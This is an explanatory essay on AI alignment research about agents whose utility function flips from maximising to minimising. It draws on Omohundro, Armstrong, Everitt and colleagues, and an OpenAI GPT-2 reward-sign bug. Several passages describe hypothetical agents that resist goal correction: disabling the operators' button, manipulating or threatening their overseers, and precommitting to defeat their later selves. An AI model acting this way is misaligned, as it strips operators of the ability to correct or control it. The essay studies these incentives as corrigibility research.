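# Flipping the sign of a utility function: agents that switch from maximising to minimising, and what they do before the switch

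## What changes when a maximiser becomes a minimiser

Before a sign flip, an agent acts to make some quantity as large as it can. Afterwards, it acts to make the same quantity as small as it can. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems whose goals match what their designers intend, use the flip as a test case because designers may need to change the goal of a system that is already running. A reversal is about the simplest such change to write down, since it only takes a minus sign. An agent that predicts the flip may have reason to prepare for it while it still has the old goal. What it has reason to do, and how strong that reason is, depends on how the designers build the switch.

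The quantity in such examples is usually paperclips, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer", a powerful machine with the trivial goal of making as many as possible. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call it the classic example of a harmless-looking goal with bad side effects. Paperclips also suit the sign flip because they are easy to count.

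### Utility functions and the minus sign

A utility function, u, gives each possible outcome a number. Here the number is the count of paperclips, so an outcome with 400 clips gets 400. Agents seldom know for certain what an act will lead to, so they also need a way to rate acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out the standard rating, expected utility. To calculate it, an agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given the act, then adds up the products.

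EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × u(o)

A u-maximiser takes the act with the highest expected u, and a u-minimiser takes the act with the lowest. Here, an agent "prefers" one act to another only in the sense that its rule picks the first over the second. Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret the probabilities in the expected-utility formula, but flipping the sign doesn't affect that dispute because it changes only u.

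Suppose a machine can bend wire in two ways. The steady method always yields 50 clips. The fast method yields 120 clips half the time and jams the other half, yielding none. The table gives the expected value of each method under three utility functions.

| Procedure | u | 10u + 3 | minus u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 50 clips for certain | 50 | 503 | −50 |
| Fast: 120 clips or none, at even odds | 60 | 603 | −60 |
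| The agent picks | fast | fast | steady |

An agent with utility function 10u + 3 has the same preferences as one with u, measured on a different scale, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius measure the same temperature. It is not ten times as keen on paperclips. Multiplying u by a number a and adding a number b changes the expected utility of each act to a times its old value plus b. The order of the acts therefore depends only on the sign of a. It stays the same if a is positive and reverses if a is negative, and every act ties if a is zero. This is why the encyclopedia includes only positive multipliers in its list of changes that leave an agent's choices the same.

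The flip reverses an agent's choices between gambles as well as its ranking of outcomes. This matters because two agents can rank outcomes the same way and still choose differently between gambles. The encyclopedia gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If the walker assigns utility 5 to being dry but encumbered, 0 to being wet, and 10 to being dry and free, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

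Flipping the sign also reverses preferences between gambles. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the expected value of minus u is minus the expected value of u for every act. If one gamble beat another before the flip, it now loses by the same margin, and ties remain ties. With the first set of numbers, the flipped walker leaves the umbrella at home and hopes for rain (the flip is added here and is not in the encyclopedia's example). *Utility function*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the content of a utility function in terms of intervals. For example, the step from vanilla ice cream to chocolate might be 60% of the size of the step from no ice cream to vanilla, with both steps going up. After a sign flip, the ratio is still 60%, but both steps go down.

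Flipping the sign can turn a risk-averse agent into a risk-seeking one, even though nobody edited its attitude to risk. Suppose the maximiser's utility is the square root of the clip count, so that each extra clip adds less than the one before. It picks the steady procedure because its expected utility is about 7.1, compared with 5.5 for the fast one. Its flipped version picks the fast one.

### What the agent keeps

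The flip changes only the sign of u in the formula. The probabilities, which represent what the agent knows, and the list of acts, which represents what it can do, don't depend on u. The flipped agent therefore has the same knowledge, skill and resources as the old one.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model, an agent picks the available strategy whose final state has the highest utility. Its resources and the workings of the world determine which strategies are available, and its utility function determines only which one it picks. Extra resources can add strategies but never remove any, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent will take whatever resources it can get with little effort, unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. If we replace the utility function u with minus u, a step that is not in their paper, the agent has the same strategies available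 but picks the one whose final state has the lowest u. The minimiser therefore has just as much use for energy and matter as the maximiser had. Any part of the world that made no difference to u also makes none to minus u, so people living there who were at risk of the paperclip maximiser using their surroundings as raw material are still at risk after the flip.

When a paperclip maximiser becomes a minimiser, it puts its knowledge to the opposite use. It once used its record of every warehouse to decide which stores to guard, and now uses it to decide where to start melting clips. Electricity and money keep their full value because they serve any purpose. A press that can only stamp clips is useless to the minimiser, and a liability for as long as somebody else might run it.

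### Where the bottom is

The quantity an agent maximises or minimises may be asymmetric, even though the two operations are mathematical mirror images. A paperclip count, for example, cannot fall below zero. A maximiser can always score higher by making one more clip, within the limits of matter. A minimiser is finished once it has destroyed every clip and can be sure that no more will appear, because no act then scores better than any other. This does not make it harmless, and in practice its work would continue for a long time, because even a one-in-a-million chance that a clip survives in a drawer keeps the expected count above zero, as does the chance that a person makes a new one.

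A quantity that can go negative doesn't bottom out at zero. A bank balance can sink further into debt for as long as somebody will lend, and a measure of welfare that counts suffering as negative can keep falling. A minimiser's behaviour depends on whether a worst outcome exists and what that outcome is, not on where zero falls on the scale. If the utility function u has a minimum of 0, for example, 10u + 3 ranks outcomes in the same order but has a minimum of 3.

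Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry on a wiki about AI alignment, treats a flipped sign as an engineering problem. If designers gave a powerful system a complete account of human values, V, a single fault could make it optimise minus V. It would then aim at whatever V ranks lowest, which could be worse than everyone's death. The entry considers adding a decoy term that ranks a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string written on it as the worst possible event. If a cosmic ray then flipped the sign, the system would fill the universe with such paper rather than produce anything worse. The entry rejects this idea because the paper would only ever appear if the system's own utility function singled it out, so the unflipped system could best prevent it by deleting the decoy term from its successors.

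The entry's preferred remedy is to give the system a limited task and never store in it a description of anything people would find worse than death, so that it has nothing of that kind to aim at after a flip. One commenter doubts that anybody can learn what people value without learning what they abhor, since valuing is a matter of comparison. Another notes that a system built this way would be indifferent if it ever had to choose between everyone's death and something worse. The second objection seems to me to identify an inherent drawback of the remedy, and whether the remedy is still worthwhile depends on how likely one thinks such a choice is.

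### Why anyone would change an agent's goal

Designers make mistakes, and an operator who finds one in a running system's goal will want to correct it, but the system may resist. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in February 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it.

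An agent rates a change to its own utility function as it rates any other event, by the expected utility of what follows. After the change, its actions will serve a different function and will usually produce less utility as measured by the current one. The agent therefore rates the change below no change and has a reason to prevent it. Omohundro (2009) gives an example in *AGI-08 Talk* that amounts to a sign flip. A book-loving agent acquires the goal of burning books, and then acts against its old goal rather than just neglecting it.

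Omohundro allowed three exceptions to his claim that agents will try to preserve their utility functions. A utility function might refer to its own stored form and reward a change to it. It might take up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting an unused part. Or an agent might add a desire for revenge and show it to its rivals as a deterrent. None of these exceptions helps an operator who wants to correct a paperclip maximiser. Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the argument to such a machine and add that a system with a mis-specified goal could have incentives to deceive or manipulate the people trying to fix it. However, their theorems concern resources, and the argument for goal preservation is still informal. It also assumes that the agent judges the future by its present utility function, which not every design does.

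Stuart Armstrong's *Proper value learning through indifference* (2014) considers systems that learn their values as they develop, with feedback from people they have reason to trust. Such a system needs interim values, which should change when the right people correct them and stay fixed otherwise. But the system will also apply its interim values to the correction process. A strong system might threaten the people who give the feedback, while a weaker one might ask them leading questions or merely choose the order in which it processes evidence, which its programmers would find hard to spot. Armstrong wanted an agent that neither resists a change of values nor seeks one, a property he called indifference.

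Armstrong introduced the sign flip as a test case in a short LessWrong post in 2016. The post proposes an agent that maximises u and later minimises it, with the sign depending on a random event that the agent will observe. One reader didn't see why this was needed, since one could write the date of the switch directly into the utility function. Armstrong replied that he was trying to implement value change, and that going from u to minus u was "the easiest example" of it. Ideally, he wanted a u-maximiser that is indifferent to becoming a maximiser of minus u, which would in turn be indifferent to the next change. He thought that a standard utility function probably could not express this.

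A sign flip is the easiest example of a goal change to write, because it needs no second goal, but it is about as hard for the agent as an example can be. If operators switched a machine from making paperclips to making staples, it would need wire both before and after the switch, so one plan could serve both goals. No plan can serve both u and minus u, because any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. A sign flip should therefore reveal any motive the design leaves the agent to protect its old goal.

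### A flip that nobody foresaw

A sign flip has happened by accident, at OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and trained it further on human judgements. In one task, people saw four continuations of a passage from a novel and picked the most positive and happy one. From such choices the team trained a second network to predict a reward, r, and then adjusted the language model to earn more of it. Reward alone drives a model into gibberish that happens to score well, so the team subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model's word probabilities (the KL penalty):

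R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model assigns to it, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes a bug, introduced while the code was being reorganised, that reversed the sign of the reward. That would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the model kept writing natural English while seeking the lowest possible ratings. The paper does not print the faulty formula. Its description fits −r − β log(π/ρ), a formula inferred here, in which the penalty is reversed twice and the reward only once. The team had told its labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The paper describes the result as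 "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The team slept through the training run and discovered the problem only after it ended. The paper suggests that a stop cord like the one on Toyota's assembly lines, available to every labeller, could have prevented it.

Two points from the paperclip case also apply to a real system. The penalty preserved the model's command of English, which the model then used for the opposite goal. What it produced depended on what was rated lowest, which the instructions to labellers had helped determine.

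The case is a poor match in other respects. The reversed quantity was a training signal, not a utility function that GPT-2 consulted to choose its actions. The account also gives no sign that the run began with the correct reward and changed halfway, so there may have been no period before the switch. Most importantly, nobody told the model about the error and nothing it had learned indicated that a reversal was coming, so it had no reason to act in advance.

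Whether or not anyone intends the flip, an agent has a reason to act beforehand if it predicts that its goal will reverse and its utility function makes the reversal matter now. In Arbital's decoy example, nobody intends the flip, but the system has reason to prepare because it knows that a cosmic ray could cause one. If an operator scheduled a flip and kept it secret, the agent would carry on as if its goal were permanent.

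## A utility that depends on time and a utility that is replaced

"Maximise paperclips until Friday, then minimise them" could describe two different agents. One has a fixed utility function in which clips are good until Friday and bad from then on. The other has a utility function in which clips are good at all times, and on Friday somebody replaces that function with its negative. Both agents make clips on Monday and destroy them on Saturday. But on Monday the first agent has reason to make clips that will be easy to destroy, while the second, if it knows about the replacement, has reason to make clips that nobody can destroy.

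### Two ways to write the switch

Let p(t) be the number of paperclips in existence at the end of day t. The switch comes at the end of day s, and the agent's work ends on day T. An agent with a time-dependent utility adds up the daily counts, with a plus sign up to the switch and a minus sign after it:

U = p(1) + … + p(s) − p(s+1) − … − p(T)

An agent whose utility depends on time uses the same formula every day. The formula includes the minus signs for later days from the start, so the agent accounts for them in its earliest plans.

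An agent with a replaced utility has two functions and uses one at a time:

- until the end of day s, it chooses the act with the highest expected p(T);
- after day s, it chooses the act with the lowest expected p(T).

Before the switch, this agent's utility function depends on the clips that exist at the very end, long after the function itself changes. The switch is not part of that function, so an agent that foresees the switch treats it as an event that threatens the clips, much as it would treat a flood.

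Writers on the subject don't use these names consistently. In *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function*, a forum post about choosing a career, "time-dependent" refers to preferences that change as the author gets older, which is closer to replacement. The author would accept a loss of 50 units of utility today for a gain of 1 on every later day, but worries that those gains might be neutral or negative under tomorrow's preferences. The difficulty is that the author expects to have a different utility function tomorrow. With a single function that included dates, the author could calculate whether to accept the loss. If the daily gain became neutral after n days, the trade would be worthwhile only if n were more than 50.

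### The weekday puzzle

Both kinds of agent appear in the comments under Armstrong's 2016 post, where the participants took several messages to realise that they had different ones in mind. When someone suggested a function that depends on time, Armstrong first replied that this was easy for a reward function, but that his agent had a utility function. A participant responded that a utility function can range over whole histories of the universe, so a designer can make the agent care about different things in different parts of the history.

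A reward arrives step by step, so it is easy to see how its sign could change on a set date. *Utility versus Reward function*, a later post, defines a reward function over the agent's actions and observations so far, and a utility function over states of the world. It proves that for an agent that will act a known, finite number of times, every reward function has an equivalent utility function, meaning one that leads to the same choices, and vice versa. If the agent might act for ever, every bounded reward function that discounts the future still has an equivalent utility function, but some utility functions have no equivalent reward function. This doesn't affect a designer who wants a dated switch, who can start from dated rewards and convert them to a utility function. The proofs assume that the agent calculates its expectations perfectly.

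Armstrong then set a puzzle in which u rises in proportion to the number of paperclips. For the first week, the agent can neither make nor destroy paperclips because it has to build its infrastructure first. Its designers want it to maximise u on Monday, minimise u on Tuesday, and maximise u again from Wednesday onwards. Armstrong asked how they could achieve this, and how they could do so without the agent simply turning itself off for Tuesday.

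A commenter answered with an integral, which in slightly tidier notation is

U = ∫ σ(t) p(t) dt, where σ(t) is −1 during the first Tuesday and +1 at all other times.

This is a time-dependent utility with a continuous clock instead of separate days. The commenter thought such an agent might spend both Monday and Tuesday building infrastructure. It would gain nothing by turning itself off, because Tuesday's clips count whether or not it is running.

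Armstrong didn't see how this would work. The agent cannot make any clips in the first week, so Tuesday's count is zero whatever it does, and it should behave as if nothing special happened on Tuesday. His remark about the agent turning itself off was about a different case, in which he expected Monday's agent to shut itself down to stop Tuesday's version from ruining its infrastructure.

The commenter had misread the timetable, but accepted the conclusion and asked whether Armstrong wanted the agent to sabotage itself on Tuesday or keep building. Under the integral it would keep building, because on Tuesday it has "no influence over paperclips now" and can affect only later paperclips, which count in its favour.

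Each of them was right about the agent they had in mind. Under the integral, Tuesday's agent still values clips positively from Wednesday onward, so a half-built factory is worth as much to it as it was on Monday. Under replacement, Tuesday's agent minimises clips over the whole future, and in a week without clips it does that best by wrecking the machinery that would make them. Monday's agent therefore does better if no agent is in control on Tuesday. The puzzle distinguishes the two designs well because the clip count cannot change on the day of the flip, so if the agent does anything unusual that day, its utility function has been replaced.

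The commenter then offered a revised case to show what a time-dependent utility function would do when the number of clips could change. The agent now has all the infrastructure it needs, and clips count in its favour from Monday to Wednesday and against it from Thursday onwards. As soon as it learns of this pattern, it starts making clips from a material with a low melting point and builds a furnace. At midnight on Wednesday it puts the clips in the furnace. If it suspects that other paperclips exist elsewhere, it also starts building machines to find and destroy them, though it won't destroy any before Thursday. The agent's utility function favoured this plan from the start, so melting the clips doesn't mean that the function has changed.

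### The ten-day example

The contrast is easier to check with invented numbers. An agent acts for ten days, and the switch comes at the end of day 5. It can make 10 paperclips a day by hand, or it can spend four days building a factory that then makes 60 a day. It can also spend one day sealing a vault, which protects the clips that exist by then. It can destroy 50 unprotected clips a day.

With a time-dependent utility, the agent's score is the sum of the end-of-day counts for days 1 to 5, minus the sum for days 6 to 10.

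| Plan | Counts, days 1 to 5 | Counts, days 6 to 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make clips by hand, destroy them on day 6 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 150 − 0 = 150 |
| Build the factory, run it on day 5, then destroy the clips | 0, 0, 0, 0, 60 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| Make clips by hand for four days, seal them in the vault on day 5 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 140 − 200 = −60 |

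Handwork scores higher because it produces clips early, and each clip scores a point for each day it exists before the switch. A clip made on day 1 has scored five points by the end of day 5. The factory is ready in time for only one day of useful production.

A bigger factory wouldn't raise the score. If it made 90 clips on day 5, the agent could destroy only 50 of them by the end of day 6, and the score would again be 50. Each of the other 40 clips would earn a point on day 5 and lose it on day 6.

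The same scoring explains the furnace from the comment thread. Suppose the clips were tougher, so that the agent could destroy only 20 a day by hand. It would have 30 clips left at the end of day 6 and 10 at the end of day 7, and its score would fall from 150 to 110. If it spent day 5 building a furnace that restored the old rate of 50 a day, it would finish that day with 40 clips instead of 50, destroy them all on day 6, and score 140, so it would give up a day's production to make its clips easier to destroy.

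The vault is the worst of the three plans for this agent. The agent loses a day's production before the switch, and then 40 indestructible clips count against it for five days.

Now suppose that the same agent has a replaced utility and foresees the switch. Its present function counts the clips at the end of day 10. Unprotected clips won't last that long, because its later self will destroy them, while clips in the vault will. It therefore ranks the vault above the pile of loose clips, the reverse of the order in the table. (It has other ways to protect its clips, which come later.)

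The two agents rank the vault and the loose clips differently because, on day 1, the first agent already counts days 6 to 10 as negative and the second doesn't. They would still disagree if the second agent added up all ten daily counts, as the first does, instead of looking only at the last. Its function would then have plus signs on all ten days until the switch and minus signs on all ten afterwards. Under the function it has before the switch, the vault is worth 140 + 200 = 340 and the loose clips are worth 150, since they disappear on day 6, so the second agent still prefers the vault.

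The way of counting also matters because a fixed function that depended only on the final count could not produce a switch. Day 10 falls after the flip, so the count would carry a minus sign and the agent would be a minimiser from the first day. To get an agent that makes clips and later destroys them out of one function, the designers have to include the counts from earlier days.

### Whether the later self keeps the plan

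Suppose the agent with the time-dependent utility recalculates its best plan on the morning of day 6. The first five counts are already fixed and add 150 to the score of every plan still open, so they don't change how those plans rank. The agent should therefore get the remaining counts as low as possible, which is what it planned on day 1. It has no conflict with its later self, and so no reason to hide anything from that self or restrict what it can do.

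Economists studied the general problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who plans consumption and can reconsider the plan at later dates. The weight the person gives a future pleasure can depend on how far away it is or on its calendar date. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne next September 26, which might matter because of how soon the date is or because it is his birthday. A weight based on distance will probably grow as the day approaches, while a weight based on the calendar date stays the same and so gives the person no reason to revise the plan.

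A time-dependent sign is a calendar weight of this kind. The agent gives day 8 a minus sign whether it evaluates that day from day 1 or from day 7. With a replaced utility, the sign of day 8 depends on when the agent evaluates it, and is plus from day 5 but minus from day 6.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an exact condition for an agent to keep its plans. They write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent gives on day k to a reward on day t. The agent is time-consistent if, whatever its environment, the plan it forms on an early day is still its best plan on later days. They prove that this holds exactly when, for every day k, there is a number α(k) such that

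d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

The weights on future dates may all grow or shrink together, but their proportions must stay as they were on the first day. For example, an agent meets this condition if it cares equally about all rewards up to a fixed date and not at all about later ones. It knows in advance when it will stop caring and plans for that.

An agent that always cares about only the next two steps fails the condition. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which such an agent can collect a reward at any step, but the reward is a little larger if it waits. At each step it plans to wait once and collect at the next. It then reasons the same way at the next step, so it waits forever and collects nothing.

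The paper's weights run from 0 to 1, so none are negative. This report adds negative weights to show where the sign flip differs from the cases that economists usually discuss. The time-dependent agent gives the first five days a weight of +1 and the last five a weight of −1. It uses the same list every day, so the multiplier α(k) is always 1 and the agent is consistent. The replaced agent, in the version that adds up all ten counts, uses a list of all +1s before the switch and all −1s afterwards. Its second list is also an exact multiple of its first, as the condition seems to require, but the multiplier is −1.

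Lattimore and Hutter don't have to deal with this because their weights can't be negative. If negative weights are allowed, the condition has to require a positive multiplier, because replacing u with 10u + 3 doesn't change an agent's choices, while replacing it with −u reverses its preferences. A person whose weights change with distance will usually still agree with some of the old plan, whereas an agent whose utility changes sign will rate the plan it used to consider best as the worst.

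### Operators who decide later

The time-dependent agent is well behaved, but its scheduled flip isn't the value change Armstrong wanted. The designers set the date of the flip before the agent starts work, so the schedule can't reflect anything the operators learn later.

The agent would also resist a change to the schedule. Suppose that on day 3 the operators decide to move the flip to the end of that day, two days early. If they succeed, the agent will destroy its 30 clips on day 4 and make no more. By its original function, this is worth 10 + 20 + 30 = 60, compared with 150 if the schedule stays as it is, so the agent has reason to stop them and avoid losing 90 points. It would also lose points if the flip came later, because every clip that still exists on day 6 counts against it. The agent therefore accepts the one reversal its designers wrote into its function, but has the usual incentive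 to prevent any other. The commenter who proposed the furnace conceded something close to this, saying that it would be much harder to get an agent to submit to changes that people choose at the time and not try to game them.

A good reply to this objection is that a utility function can range over whole histories, which can include what the operators do. Instead of "minus after day 5", the designers can write "minus after the operators press the button", which leaves the date open. The function can also take into account how an outcome was reached. A commenter under *Utility versus Reward function* described two worlds, the second better than the first, where the only way to get from the first to the second is to kill everybody and replace them with happier people. A function that rated only the final state would rate this move as an improvement. The reply was that the function could depend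 on the entire history of states, so that a world reached by killing gets a lower rating than the same world without the killing. By the same method, a designer can make the value of a clip depend on any earlier event.

I think this reply is correct but incomplete, and that Armstrong's first response, that dates are easy only for reward functions, is wrong. A function that can express the operators' decision also gives the agent a reason to influence that decision. In the ten-day example, suppose that clips count as good until the operators press a button and as bad from then on, and that they intend to press it at the end of day 5. If they do, the agent can score at most 150. If they never press it, the agent can build its factory in the first four days, run it for the remaining six, and score 1,260. Even if it spent all of day 1 disabling the button and started on the factory a day late,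 it would score 900. The agent has the same function throughout, so it doesn't conflict with its later self, but it now has a reason to stop the operators from pressing the button.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) opens with a scenario that illustrates this difficulty. A person sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of misbehaviour. The AI can still misbehave if it first takes control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which might be only a slight extra difficulty for a sufficiently intelligent system. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) uses the term in its title for the version that concerns goals, in which an agent manipulates the process that selects its values.

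It would help if the function could refer to something the agent cannot influence. A commenter under *Proper value learning through indifference* explained why this is hard to arrange early in a system's development. Designers can easily make a function depend on an input field that the programmers control, but a system that can affect the programmers can affect the field. Designers would like the function to refer instead to a fact about the right values that neither the programmers nor the system can alter, but nobody yet knows how to define one safely. The random event in Armstrong's 2016 post is outside the agent's control, but a capable agent can usually influence an operator's decision.

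*Learning values versus indifference* compares an agent that is uncertain about its values with one that is indifferent to changes in them. The uncertain agent has a motive to learn more about its values and to protect the learning process, but also a motive to manipulate those values. The indifferent agent accepts a change without objecting, but it also doesn't care whether the learning goes ahead.

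The reply about histories also assumes that the designers know what to write. For a sign flip they do, because the second function is the negative of the first. But an operator who discovers a mistake in a running system may want a function that nobody had thought of when the system was built. The designers could write "whatever function the operators type in", but then the agent does best if the operators type in one that is easy to satisfy. At the extreme, the designers could assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent behaves exactly as a cooperative agent would, and 0 to all others. This is a valid utility function, and an agent that maximised it would never resist a correction. But the designers would need to know in advance what a cooperative agent would do in every situation to write it down.

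## Whether the agent foresees the switch, and by which values it judges the future

A paperclip maximiser that will become a minimiser on Friday has reason to prepare only if it predicts the switch and uses its current utility function to judge what its later self will do. If it predicts the switch but judges Saturday by the function it will have on Saturday, it has nothing to prevent, because the minimiser will do well according to that function.

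In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) reached the same two premises by asking when an agent that can rewrite its own goal would choose to do so. They conclude that Omohundro's drive to protect a goal operates only if the agent anticipates the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function.

### Three ways to value the future

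At each step in their model, the agent chooses both what to do to the world and which utility function it will have at the next step. It can leave itself unchanged by choosing the same function again. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores of all future steps, multiplying each by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay.

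The paper compares three formulas for the value of an act at step t. Here h(k) is everything that has happened by the end of step k, u_t is the utility function the agent has at step t, and the sums run over every k from t onwards.

- Hedonistic: E₁ Σ γ^(k−t) u_(k+1)(h(k))
- Ignorant: E₁ Σ γ^(k−t) u_t(h(k))
- Realistic: E₂ Σ γ^(k−t) u_t(h(k))

E₁ is the expected value if the agent's present policy, its rule for choosing acts, continues to choose its later acts. E₂ is the expected value if each later act comes from the policy the agent has at that time, which is what will really happen.

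For example, suppose a chess program whose utility is the reward it gets for winning discovers a bug in the text interface that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent uses the bug because it scores every future step by the utility function it will have then, and no game of chess can score more than 1. The ignorant agent values using the bug and leaving it alone equally, because it assumes it will keep playing good chess either way, so it might use the bug by accident. The realistic agent leaves the bug alone because it judges the future by its current utility, which rewards winning, and it foresees that it would have no reason to win after using the bug.

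Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each case. For realistic agents, they show that if the first policy is the best one by the original utility function u₁, every policy the agent later gives itself will also choose the best acts by u₁. In the proof, an agent that has chosen well so far considers a successor that would choose badly after some possible observation. Every observation has some chance of occurring in the model, so installing that successor has a lower expected value than leaving things as they are, and the agent won't do it. The same reasoning applies to the next step. An agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to calculate faster.

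Hibbard had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent changes itself only if the change is a strict improvement, since otherwise the effort would be pointless. It therefore keeps its old goal whenever its options are tied. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result thus also holds for an ignorant agent, whose options are all tied. Their own theorem covers realistic agents, however they break ties.

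### The three agents and the sign flip

The paper does not discuss sign flips, so the application below is new. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, so the flipped version of u is 1 − u, which leads to the same choices as −u.

Suppose the agent in the ten-day example has a button that flips its own utility function, and nobody else intends to press it. If u is the number of clips at the end of day 10, the best plan is to build the factory in four days and run it for six, which yields 360 clips. The ignorant agent expects 360 clips whether or not it presses the button first, but if it presses the button on day 1, it will end up with none. The realistic agent assigns a value of 0 to pressing the button, so it does not press it.

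Adding a constant to a utility function can change the hedonistic agent's decision, because this agent compares scores from two different functions. The constant makes no difference to the other two agents, and it normally has no effect on an agent's choices. Suppose u is the share of a warehouse that clips fill, and the agent can fill only 30% of it, so it scores 0.3 a step as a maximiser. The flipped function could be 1 − u or −u, and either would produce the same minimiser. Under 1 − u, the agent can empty the warehouse and score 1 a step, so it welcomes the flip. Under −u, its best possible score is 0, so it avoids the flip.

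A hedonistic agent that expects a flip on a fixed date scores the days before the flip by u and the days after it by minus u. Apart from a one-step difference in how the paper counts time steps, this is the time-dependent utility of the previous section, so the agent follows the same plan. The two agents differ only if they can change their utility functions. The time-dependent agent would refuse, whereas the hedonistic agent would adopt any function that was easier to satisfy.

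### When somebody else makes the change

The theorem about realistic agents covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, and a footnote sets aside changes by its creators. Yet the paper also lists correction as a problem for realistic agents. If the designers gave the agent the wrong function and want to replace it, "The agent will resist such changes."

The realistic formula depends on which policy will choose the later acts, not on who installed it. In the ten-day example, an agent that keeps its goal can end with 360 clips, while one that becomes a minimiser after day 5 can save at most 40, by using the vault. The flip leaves it with 320 fewer clips whether the agent or an operator presses the button. The agent can avoid flipping itself by doing nothing, but it has to act to prevent a flip that an operator has scheduled, and it will act if it has a way to do so that reduces its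 final total by fewer than 320 clips.

The theorem shows how a realistic agent ranks the two futures, but not that it will resist the change. To resist, the agent also needs an action that makes the change less likely, and a proof about resistance would need a model in which something outside the agent can rewrite the agent. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied agents in environments that can read and write the agent's program, and found that this raises the question of the agent's mortality.

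There is also a gap in the claim that a realistic agent will leave its own goal alone, since the theorem assumes that it always picks the best act. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed this assumption. Their agent may pick any act whose value is within a small amount ε of the best. They prove that after t steps of possible self-modification, the value it loses can be as large as

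min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) )

where the second term is the most that any agent could gain from that point on. The possible loss grows exponentially until it reaches everything there is to lose.

A sign flip shows why (the numbers are added here). With γ = 0.9, the highest discounted return an agent can expect is 10. Because of discounting, a flip 66 steps from now would reduce the value it calculates now by less than 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 could therefore schedule its own reversal, even though it could lose the full 10 once the 66 steps have passed.

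Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that choose the act they judge best but have a slightly wrong utility function, an inaccurate picture of the world or the wrong discount factor. Their formulas describe the worst case, and they don't claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly. But an agent that satisfies both premises can still fail to prevent a distant flip if it is careless about small losses.

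### The spendthrift and the planner

Economists had a version of the first premise sixty years before AI researchers did. Strotz used the word "spendthrift" for a man who doesn't notice that the weights he gives to future dates keep shifting and changing his plans. He follows the start of one plan, then the start of the next, so his actual spending over the years matches none of them.

A man who does notice can precommit, which means removing some of his later options or arranging a penalty for using them. Strotz himself took his salary in twelve payments a year instead of nine, although this meant losing some interest. Or the man can accept that he won't keep to his ideal plan, and choose the best plan that he will actually follow. Strotz calls this consistent planning. He thought that people would precommit more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities, since uncertainty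 gives them a reason to keep their options open.

Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers. The eldest decides each year how to share out the income from an estate, and everyone knows that the eldest living brother will die each year. The current eldest can set up a trust that his successors cannot revoke, or he can be especially generous to his favourites now because they will soon be out of favour. Both options require him to know who will succeed him and to care about the estate according to his own values.

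According to Shefrin (2025), when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds, for example by putting a task off until tomorrow and then putting it off again. The distinction between agents that overlook such a change and agents that allow for it also applies to a full reversal, as in the ten-day example.

The agent that overlooks the switch expects to be a maximiser for all ten days. It could make 100 clips by hand in that time, but 360 with the factory, so it spends the first four days building the factory. On day 5 it makes 60 clips. Then it becomes a minimiser, destroys 50 of them on day 6 and the other 10 on day 7, and ends with 0.

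The agent that allows for the switch makes 40 clips by hand in four days and seals them in the vault on the fifth, so it still has 40 at the end of day 10. In Strotz's terms, sealing the vault is a precommitment. Consistent planning without the vault would not have saved any clips, because the agent could make at most 60 before the switch and its later self would have five days to destroy them at 50 a day.

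The table adds an agent that predicts the switch but judges by its later function, as the hedonistic agent does.

| Agent | Does it predict the switch? | Function by which it judges day 10 | What it does before the switch | Clips at the end of day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant agent, or spendthrift | No | u | Builds the factory and makes 60 clips | 0 |
| Realistic agent, or planner who precommits | Yes | u | Makes 40 clips and seals them in the vault | 40 |
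| Hedonistic agent | Yes | minus u | Has no reason to make clips | 0 |

Only an agent that foresees the switch and judges the future by its current values has any clips left. The operators may well prefer an agent that doesn't foresee the switch, because it won't resist the flip or leave a vault that obstructs its later self. But an agent that ignores changes to itself might also flip or damage itself by accident.

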